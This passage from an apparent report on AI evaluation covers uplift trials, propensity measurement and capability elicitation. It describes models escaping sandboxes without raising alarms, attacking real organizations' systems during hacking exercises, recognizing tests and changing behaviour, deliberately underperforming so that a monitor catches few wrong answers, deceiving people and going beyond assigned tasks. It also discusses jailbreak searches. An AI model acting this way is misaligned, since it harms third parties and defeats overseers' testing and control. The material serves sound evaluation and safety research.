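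This result is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a modest harm or a large benefit, but a fivefold improvement like the one AISI found for written protocols is unlikely.

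People with models tended to get further before failing. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of people with models succeeded than of people without. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see where the model group went wrong in one task, assembling two specified pieces of DNA. Choosing the right components requires only analysis on a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 participants chose correctly, but many of them had ordered several components and then used the wrong ones.

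| Stage reached by the 77 people with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, it suggests that bad advice, and not only a lack of practical skill, kept the success rate low.

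### Uplift in hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern from a randomized trial that RAND ran for AISI. The 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with access to AI tools. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks could not reveal much uplift. Most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

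For novices, the models helped most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the models gave beginners some basic skills, or the motivation to continue. Half of the participants with AI got refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down.

### Why an expert's search can overstate what a novice gets

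An expert who searches for a prompt already knows a good deal about the answer. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks and use technical terms that a novice may not know. A model might choose the right DNA components when given all the relevant sequences and constraints, but a novice may not realize the model needs them.

Novices also have trouble recognizing a good answer. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants with access to models scored only about 45% on average when they said they were 100% confident. Most of them tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, so beginners may often have replaced right answers with wrong ones. In the laboratory trial, people with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more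 likely to request the right ones.

Using a model more doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using language models and then sent an average of 23 prompts a day. But those who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows people what to do with their hands.

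An evaluator who reports the best answer from thousands of optimized prompts measures a result that few novices would get without help. If the prompt behind that answer was a jailbreak, the answer may also be less accurate than the model's usual answers.

### Sharing prompts and delegating the search

However, a novice can use a prompt that someone else found. An expert can spend weeks searching for one, perhaps on a different model, and post it, and thousands of people can then copy it in seconds.

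Sharing prompts or programs helps most when everyone needs the same thing. A jailbreak with a blank space for the request can serve many users, and a working program can be as useful to a novice as to its author. But someone whose cell culture is dying has to describe that particular problem and judge the reply, and a shared prompt can't do either in advance.

The trials suggest that a shared jailbreak would have removed only a minor obstacle for many novices. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants who had access to models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, and most of their participants still failed. In the hacking trial, where refusals were common, a good jailbreak might have saved more time.

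Users could close more of the gap by delegating the whole task to an agent, a model that plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools. They would no longer have to write each prompt or choose among the answers. The gain could be large, since the best model working alone scored nearly twice as high as assisted novices in molecular biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have outperformed the median human expert at tasks such as designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. It adds that benchmark results don't establish that agents can carry out a whole experiment.

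Newer models also appear to help their users more. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial on virology protocols. Participants averaged 6.6 critical failures with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and still averaged 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent.

Rodriguez and colleagues likewise found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants in the laboratory, and that they handled poorly written prompts much better. Better handling of such prompts matters especially for novices, because a model that can interpret a vague question removes part of the expert's advantage.

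Models are not always good at writing prompts, though. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven models each looked up advice on prompting, drafted three prompts for extracting data from research papers and merged them into one. Every model extracted data less accurately with its own prompt than with a human expert's. A search that tested each prompt against known answers might do better than drafting from general advice, but a novice without known answers couldn't run one.

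The evidence that automation narrows the gap comes mostly from work on a computer. In the laboratory, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and better prompts alone might not have been enough. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

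## Measuring default propensity directly

Uplift trials study people who are trying to get something from a model, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for, such as misleading a user or breaking into a real company's computers during a simulated exercise. To find out how often this happens, an evaluator has to decide which conditions count as ordinary and then observe the model under them.

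### Difficulty and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues describe a disposition by how likely a behaviour is in each possible situation:

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

Here $v$ is the behaviour, $\pi$ describes the situation and $\theta$ describes the system's properties. The evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies the situation and records how the probability changes.

The formula is the same for capabilities and propensities, but capabilities vary with the demands of the task, while propensities vary with the incentives. For arithmetic, the demands might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. How likely a model is to give forbidden advice might depend on whether the user offers a moral justification, seems desperate or appears to be under supervision, none of which makes the advice harder to write.

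A test by AISI shows why evaluators should measure what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. Researchers told models to try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, summarizes the results from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of episodes. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm 45% of the time. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about $0.36 \times 0.45 = 16\%$ of episodes ended in an undetected escape. A stronger sandbox would reduce the 45%, while a more persuasive reason to escape might reduce the 64%, and an evaluator who knew only the 16% couldn't predict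 the effect of either change.

Voudouris and colleagues argue that the usual tests measure neither what a model can do nor what it tends to do. They compare a benchmark average to dipping eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, in a cup of tea and reporting its temperature as 62.5% because five of them reacted. Adversarial prompting covers only a tiny, contrived region of possible situations, so it can't distinguish a model that misbehaves only under bizarre provocation from one that would misbehave in many everyday situations.

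A successful search still shows what the model can produce. In the formula, it finds one point where the probability is high. The objection is to treating that point as a measure of the whole curve.

Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed alternative has its own difficulty. Nobody has a good theory of which features of a situation make a language model deceive someone, so even a careful evaluator may vary the wrong ones.

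### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

More capability rarely hurts, but a model can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. Suppose a model has to choose between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The average winnings are \$10, \$15 and \$5, so the second option is best. An overcautious model takes the \$10, and a reckless one gambles on the \$500.

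Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question an interval from $b_l$ to $b_u$ within which a model's tendency $\theta$ has to lie for it to do well. The probability of success is

$$P = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a'(b_u-\theta))}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{b_u-b_l}{2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $x = 0$. One factor in the numerator becomes small when the tendency is too low, and the other when it is too high. The denominator makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the interval. The constant $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the edges. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula turns into a standard model of capability, in which more is always better.

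The lottery question has an interval from −3 to 1, on a scale where negative numbers mean seeking risk and positive numbers mean avoiding it. With $a = 1$, the half-width $r$ is 2 and $a'$ is about 1.65. A model at −1 always chooses correctly, and one at 1 does so 54% of the time. A risk-averse model at 2 and a reckless one at −4 both choose correctly only 17% of the time.

To estimate $\theta$, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues created about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies and had GPT-4.1 assign the intervals. They then found the value of $\theta$ that best explained which questions a model got right. They tested 12 models without a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation) and with seven system prompts that pushed the model towards levels from −3 to +3. The table shows some of the results for risk aversion. The third column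 applies the formula to the lottery question, again with $a = 1$.

| Model | Risk aversion without a system prompt | Chance of the best choice | Correlation between the level requested and the level measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.34 | 99% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 | −2.79 | 63% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 1.10 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3-4B-T | 0.83 | 61% | 0.41 |

Accuracy alone would barely distinguish Llama 3.2 from Qwen 3-4B-T on this question, although one errs towards recklessness and the other towards caution.

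Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether the propensity intervals help predict which other questions a model would answer correctly. They trained a classifier to predict success from ratings of how much each question demands of 18 capabilities, then added the intervals. They scored the classifier by the chance that it ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable, adding the interval for the tendency to answer without enough knowledge raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69.

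They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks that were not designed to test propensities. When the training data included other questions from the same benchmarks, adding the intervals made no clear difference to the score (+0.0015). When the classifier predicted results on a benchmark left out of its training, adding them raised the score by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of the 12 models. This gain is statistically significant but small. The classifier also predicted whether answers would be correct, not whether actions would be harmful. It used the intervals assigned to the questions, so its success supports those intervals more directly than the estimates of $\theta$.

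*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li et al., October 2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies, including altruism, need for power and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each for an intended interval, and GPT-5.1 then assigned intervals without seeing the intended ones. The intended and assigned intervals matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions and to within one level at both ends on 83.2%. One level is a large error here, because each question is supposed to distinguish between two adjacent levels. Every intended interval extends to one end of the scale, so no single question penalizes both too much and too little of a tendency. The comparison checks the quality of the questions and doesn't estimate any model's propensities.

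### How developers estimate default rates

AI companies mostly count how often a model behaves a certain way in realistic scenarios they build, automated audits and records of actual use. Anthropic combines its audits with reports from pilot users, monitoring of internal use and a review of training data.

In a scenario test, the evaluator sets up a situation in which the model could misbehave and runs it many times. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists tests from the system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. They include tests of impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful content in public software registries.

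The result of such a test depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the earlier Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. AISI had given the model a hacking exercise, deliberately left internet access on, and switched off the safeguards that keep released models from being misused for hacking. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would attack someone during ordinary work, such as editing a spreadsheet.

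In an automated audit, an investigator model puts the tested model in various situations, and a judge model scores the transcripts. *Overview*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the audit of that model used about 2,300 sessions and 30 measures. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same notes, adds that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview served as investigators and judges, with no sign that Mythos Preview favored itself.

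Audits are useful for comparing models. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had the best overall results so far, and later found a slight decline with Mythos 5.1. But the investigator chooses the situations, so an audit score doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The number of sessions is also small. If a behaviour never appeared in 2,300 independent sessions, it could still occur in up to 0.13% of such sessions, at 95% confidence.

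Records of use can cover far more cases. Anthropic reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions for Mythos 5.1. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during one task. At a rate of 0.01%, a task with 500 independent completions would have about a 5% chance of including at least one unwanted action. The rate per task could therefore be hundreds of times higher than the rate per completion for the same behaviour.

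The measured rate depends just as much on which records are searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking evaluations with possible internet access found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth in a set it had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is one per 120 million transcripts, but most of the additional transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything.

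Automated reviewers also make mistakes. AISI used one to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the reviewer may miss some cases. For very rare behaviour, false alarms can be the bigger problem. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains the behaviour, and a reviewer catches 80% of such transcripts but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. More than 90% of the flagged transcripts would then not contain the behaviour, so somebody would have to check them before reporting a rate.

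### Models that recognize tests

A more serious problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of episodes in one of AISI's tests, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. The reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Argon included a statement that evaluators were reading that reasoning. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also finds that its newer models often recognize tests and adapt to them.

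Anthropic examined the model's internal activations during audits for evidence that it acted on the possibility of being tested, rather than only considering it. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test had shaped an actual choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of the system card, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour.

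Both are necessary for correcting a measured rate. Let $t$ be the share of episodes that the model treats as tests, $r_{\text{test}}$ its rate of misbehaviour in those episodes, and $r_{\text{real}}$ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

$$t\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-t)\,r_{\text{real}}$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it treats 96% of an evaluator's episodes as tests, the measured rate is about 0.3%. If it treats only 10% of real conversations as tests, the rate in real use is about 4.5%, or 15 times the measured rate. If the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it thought it was in a test, the measurement would be unbiased even if the model recognized every test.

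Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves, since it may misbehave more if it believes that nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's researchers recreated the hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. If a model misbehaved in 20% of apparent tests and 1% of other cases, the same shares as before would give a measured rate of about 19% and a rate in use of about 3%.

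Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its belief in a simulation may have been more an excuse than a cause. A sincere belief can also be dangerous. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems.

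Comparing episodes in which a model did and didn't suspect a test won't reveal the size of the bias, because the episodes that raised suspicion may also have offered stronger temptations. An experiment can avoid this problem by holding the scenario constant. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic inhibited the internal representations associated with recognizing a test, which lets researchers see whether behaviour changes when the suspicion is weaker. Like the tests on erased image models, this method needs a control with random changes of the same strength.

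Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognize, for example by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does. This is more difficult for agents, because simulated files and tools may contain inconsistencies that reveal the test. Evaluators also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so.

Models newer than Mythos 5 have behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models recognize the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

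### Whether a model has a default

Even with a test that no model could recognize, the evaluator would have to decide whether to test the bare model, the model with a system prompt and filters, or the whole product with its search tools and users. Voudouris and colleagues compare the bare model to a fragile glass and the filters to a padded box. The box protects the glass, but the glass is still fragile and may break if the box is shaken hard enough. They hold that no choice is right for every purpose. Evaluations should cover the system that people actually use, and safety evaluations may also need to examine the model inside it.

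Experiments by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that running a model without a system prompt is only one setting among many, not a natural default. For most combinations of model and tendency, the level they measured had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the level the system prompt requested. Anthropic likewise found Mythos 5.1 less honest when a system prompt put pressure on it. Some tendencies are harder to shift. For example, Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side about answering without enough knowledge even when told to do the opposite, though it may have been unable to follow the instruction.

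A default rate is well defined for a particular product over a particular period. The developer of a chat service can calculate it by averaging over last month's conversations, which took place with the system prompt and tools in use at the time. The result may change when the developer edits the system prompt or a new group of users arrives. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't report such an average, because other people will choose the instructions, tools and users.

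How much the choice of default matters depends on the behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. Almost any default will reveal a model that lies in nearly every setting, but an average over ordinary conversations may miss one that lies only when a system prompt threatens it with replacement.

### Reporting a curve

Voudouris and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how the probability of a behaviour changes across conditions, instead of a single rate. In the following invented example, a user puts increasing pressure on two models to give forbidden advice.

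| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Moral justification | 2% | 0.15% |
| Justification and urgency | 15% | 0.15% |
| Average if 98%, 1.9% and 0.1% of requests are of each kind | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Average if 80%, 15% and 5% are of each kind | 1.13% | 0.15% |

A developer who tested both models on the first mix of requests would find no difference between them. On the second mix, Model A gives forbidden advice more than seven times as often. A developer can use the curve to calculate the average for a new mix of requests, but can't recover the curve from the average.

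A curve might also help with situations that are too dangerous to test. Engineers estimate a material's strength from its behaviour under safe loads, and Voudouris and colleagues similarly suggest studying harmless tasks that share the relevant features with dangerous ones. This works only if behaviour changes smoothly. When Le and colleagues gradually unlocked a locked model, a curve fitted to the first half of the process would not have predicted the sharp rise that followed.

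The main practical objection is the number of samples required. Three features with five levels each give 125 combinations. With 95% confidence for each combination, detecting a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time would take about 37,000 samples in total, and detecting a one-in-a-million behaviour would take about 375 million. Evaluators can reduce this number by fitting one statistical model to all the combinations, but for the rarest behaviours they would still have to extrapolate from more common ones.

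Evaluators should include signs of monitoring among the conditions they vary. Voudouris and colleagues count these signs as incentives, so if a model behaves better when it detects them, that change is evidence about its propensities. It is harder to measure how the model behaves when it does not suspect an evaluation. If it suspects one in 96% of episodes, only 4 in every 100 can be used to estimate that behavior.

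## Input search in dangerous-capability evaluations

A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to consider harm that no test has shown, because an attacker might find a prompt that no tester tried. Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to establish an upper limit on such harm. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

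The evaluation has four steps. The evaluator first chooses a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) that a coding model inserts into a company's software each month. The evaluator then builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful task or contains easier parts of it, such as programming problems in which the model tries to insert a backdoor without a monitor noticing. In the third step, elicitation, the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance on the proxy task, perhaps by having a red team write prompts for promising attacks. Finally, the evaluator extrapolates from the proxy task to the number of backdoors to expect in real use.

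Searching over inputs improves only the elicitation step. Even a perfect search can give a misleading estimate of the risk if the proxy task leaves out the hardest part of causing the harm, the way written virology questions leave out the laboratory work.

### Two purposes of elicitation

Redwood Research distinguishes human-bounding from generalization-bounding elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates how much dangerous work a person could get from the model. A red team stands in for that person, so the evaluator has to show that the team has at least as much skill and labour. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than a lone terrorist, but not more than the whole community of people who modify open models.

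Generalization-bounding elicitation accounts for the possibility that something in deployment could trigger behaviour that the test inputs didn't. For example, a model might sandbag in an evaluation and then perform at full strength in deployment. Instead of the untrusted model, the evaluator tests a version that behaves at least as dangerously, such as one trained to do its best on the task.

Evaluators can search over input text to represent attackers or to account for behaviour that certain inputs unlock. To represent attackers, the search only has to match what they could do. To account for unlocked behaviour, it has to cover any text the model might see in deployment, including triggers like the two-space indentation in the blind sandbagging test.

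To elicit dangerous capabilities, evaluators commonly either prompt a helpful-only version of the model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood Research counts training a soft prompt as a form of fine-tuning.

Helpful-only training should remove a general reluctance to do harm, because the developer can include some harmful tasks in it. It may not remove sandbagging that affects only a few important tasks. Fine-tuning on those tasks is more direct, but it can also leave some sandbagging in place. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the rest. If the model holds back on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, where the training may not have affected it.

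Training on human demonstrations can also understate what a model can do, because the model's best strategy may differ from the one humans use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. An input search that aims at human-written answers can understate capability for the same reason.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

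The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement by the European Commission is due to begin a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply with the safety rules, though providers may choose another. The Commission notes that the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

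Providers who follow the chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must look at a model's propensities and affordances (such as the tools it can use) as well as its capabilities. The law firm BCLP lists hacking and evading human oversight among the chapter's examples of capabilities, and lawlessness and misalignment with human intent among its examples of propensities.

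Samwald and colleagues require the provider to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model, including when the model sandbags. The provider must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers, which corresponds to human-bounding elicitation, and the context in which it expects people to use the model.

### How OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities

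OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes eliciting the model's capabilities with prompting and scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. OpenAI calls the results a lower bound because more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal greater capabilities. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but can't show that it is safe, which is why Redwood Research's definition requires an upper bound.

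OpenAI makes its biology scores more conservative by counting refusals as correct answers. The table compares scores with and without this adjustment on four tests of laboratory knowledge, and lists the thresholds that OpenAI based on experts' scores.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
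| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Only the tacit knowledge result depends on the scoring method. Astra answered 38 of the test's 60 questions correctly and refused or only partly answered 16. SecureBio, an outside tester, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. On this test, that method would give $38/44 = 86\%$, also above the threshold, but it assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the others.

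OpenAI also ran a helpful-only model on some harder biology tests. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting mutations in viruses that infect bacteria, but worse at predicting how mutations affect a human protein, scoring 0.35 to the ordinary model's 0.40. A helpful-only model therefore doesn't always give the highest score, and OpenAI reports the better of the two results on the protein test.

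The number of attempts varies between tests. On ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in a browser component, OpenAI combined the progress from five attempts. On a reverse-engineering test, Astra solved 99.2% of challenges at least once in four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra had an average success rate of 59% on ten long attack scenarios but solved nine of them at least once, which is the more relevant figure for misuse.

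OpenAI's experts also gave Astra the goal of breaking into a widely used browser but withheld their own ideas to test what the model could do alone. Astra compromised one build after 29 hours and needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. A skilled attacker could help the model, so the result probably understates what the two could achieve together.

OpenAI doesn't mention optimized prompts or soft prompts in its account of these capability tests, but it did search over inputs to test its safeguards. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about as much computing as 200,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, not counting the models that wrote the attacks. The attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safety policies, which outsiders can't. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections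 against them. For jailbreaks from outside testers, OpenAI also measures how much the jailbreak reduces the model's capability, much as Nikolić and colleagues did.

Searching for jailbreaks may add little to a capability test if a helpful-only model already cooperates, since a jailbreak mostly removes refusals. The search could still matter if the model were hiding an ability. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it deliberately underperforms by default. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model doing so.

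### Matching the search to the threat

An evaluator can choose the inputs to search by asking who or what would cause the harm.

| Threat | Relevant inputs | Number to report | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A casual user | Requests in the user's own words, a few retries and jailbreaks copied from others | Share of users who obtain a correct and usable result, compared with users who have no model | Too high if experts write the prompts; too low if a jailbreak spreads after the test |
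| A skilled attacker with programming access | Many automated text prompts, repeated samples and tools, with safeguards running | Chance of a correct result within a stated number of attempts, and the cost | Too low if the attacker searches harder than the evaluator; too high if compliant but wrong answers count |
| A holder of open weights | Any text or input vectors, and fine-tuning | Best performance after fine-tuning, with the data and computing used | Usually too low, because methods improve; too high if the training supplied the skill |
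| A model acting unprompted | Ordinary tasks with realistic tools, obstacles and temptations | Rate of harmful actions per task under stated conditions | Too low if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test; too high if the evaluator chose unusually tempting tasks |

For a skilled attacker, the success rate of a single jailbreak isn't enough. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. If an attacker had ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is

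$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

If all ten attempts exploited the same weakness, the chance of success might stay close to 8.5%. Evaluators therefore have to measure how success grows with the number of attempts. OpenAI does this in its tests with attackers that adapt over a conversation.

An evaluation of an open-weight model should include fine-tuning, because anyone can fine-tune the model. The evaluation also goes out of date as prompting and scaffolding improve. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests and withdraw the model if necessary, but nobody can withdraw published weights. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a substitute for the entire machine learning research community.

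To study unprompted behaviour, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside users bring different tasks. Many of its other alignment tests use scenarios chosen to provoke bad behaviour, and it warns against treating those results as rates of bad behaviour in normal use.

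### Four combinations of results

Suppose a developer has searched for inputs that make a model break into real computer systems and has measured how often the model does so without being asked.

If a search easily finds prompts that produce the dangerous behavior, but the model very rarely produces it by default, the main danger is misuse. The developer could release the model with safeguards that make a working prompt hard to find, reserve the most dangerous functions for vetted users, and monitor accounts for repeated attempts. Publishing the weights would remove these protections. GPT-6 Astra is close to this case. OpenAI planted forbidden targets around very difficult hacking tasks, and Astra never attacked them. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. To test its monitors, OpenAI also instructed Astra to attack such a target, and some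 of the attacks succeeded.

If both results are high, filtering users' requests won't be enough, because the harm can start with an innocent request. The developer should hold back the release and change the model. The developer also needs to isolate and monitor the model when using it internally, since harm can occur before release. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents running a hacking evaluation compromised another organization's systems.

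If the search result is low but the default rate is high, the developer should suspect a problem with the search. When both measure the same behaviour in the same system, any ordinary input that often causes the behaviour would count as a successful search. The searcher may have tried only strange prompts, or tested the model without the tools it has in the product. Both results can be right if the search counts successes and the default rate counts attempts. For example, a model may often try to get around restrictions but never manage a serious break-in.

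Such a model might be acceptable for low-stakes work if users have to approve important actions. In simulated workplaces, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to ask for approval reduced its rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. The developer should still train away the tendency, because a more capable successor might succeed where this model fails.

If both results are low, the developer can release the model with routine monitoring, provided that the search was at least as thorough as the expected attackers' would be and the default test was large enough to detect the harm in question. Before publishing the weights, the developer would also need a low result after fine-tuning. New tools or better scaffolding are a reason to repeat both tests.

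### Two release decisions in September 2026

OpenAI made one release decision mainly because of what a model could do, and another because of what a model tended to do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a High dangerous-capability level until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

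On September 1, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released Astra on September 3 but initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI also described Astra as its most aligned model so far, so testing only its default behaviour would have supported a less restricted release.

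OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In one of OpenAI's tests, which asked Astra to demonstrate how flaws could be exploited, the model completed 2.4% of requests under its normal safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

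On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found what it considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says that observers expected a major improvement in its ability to work without human help.

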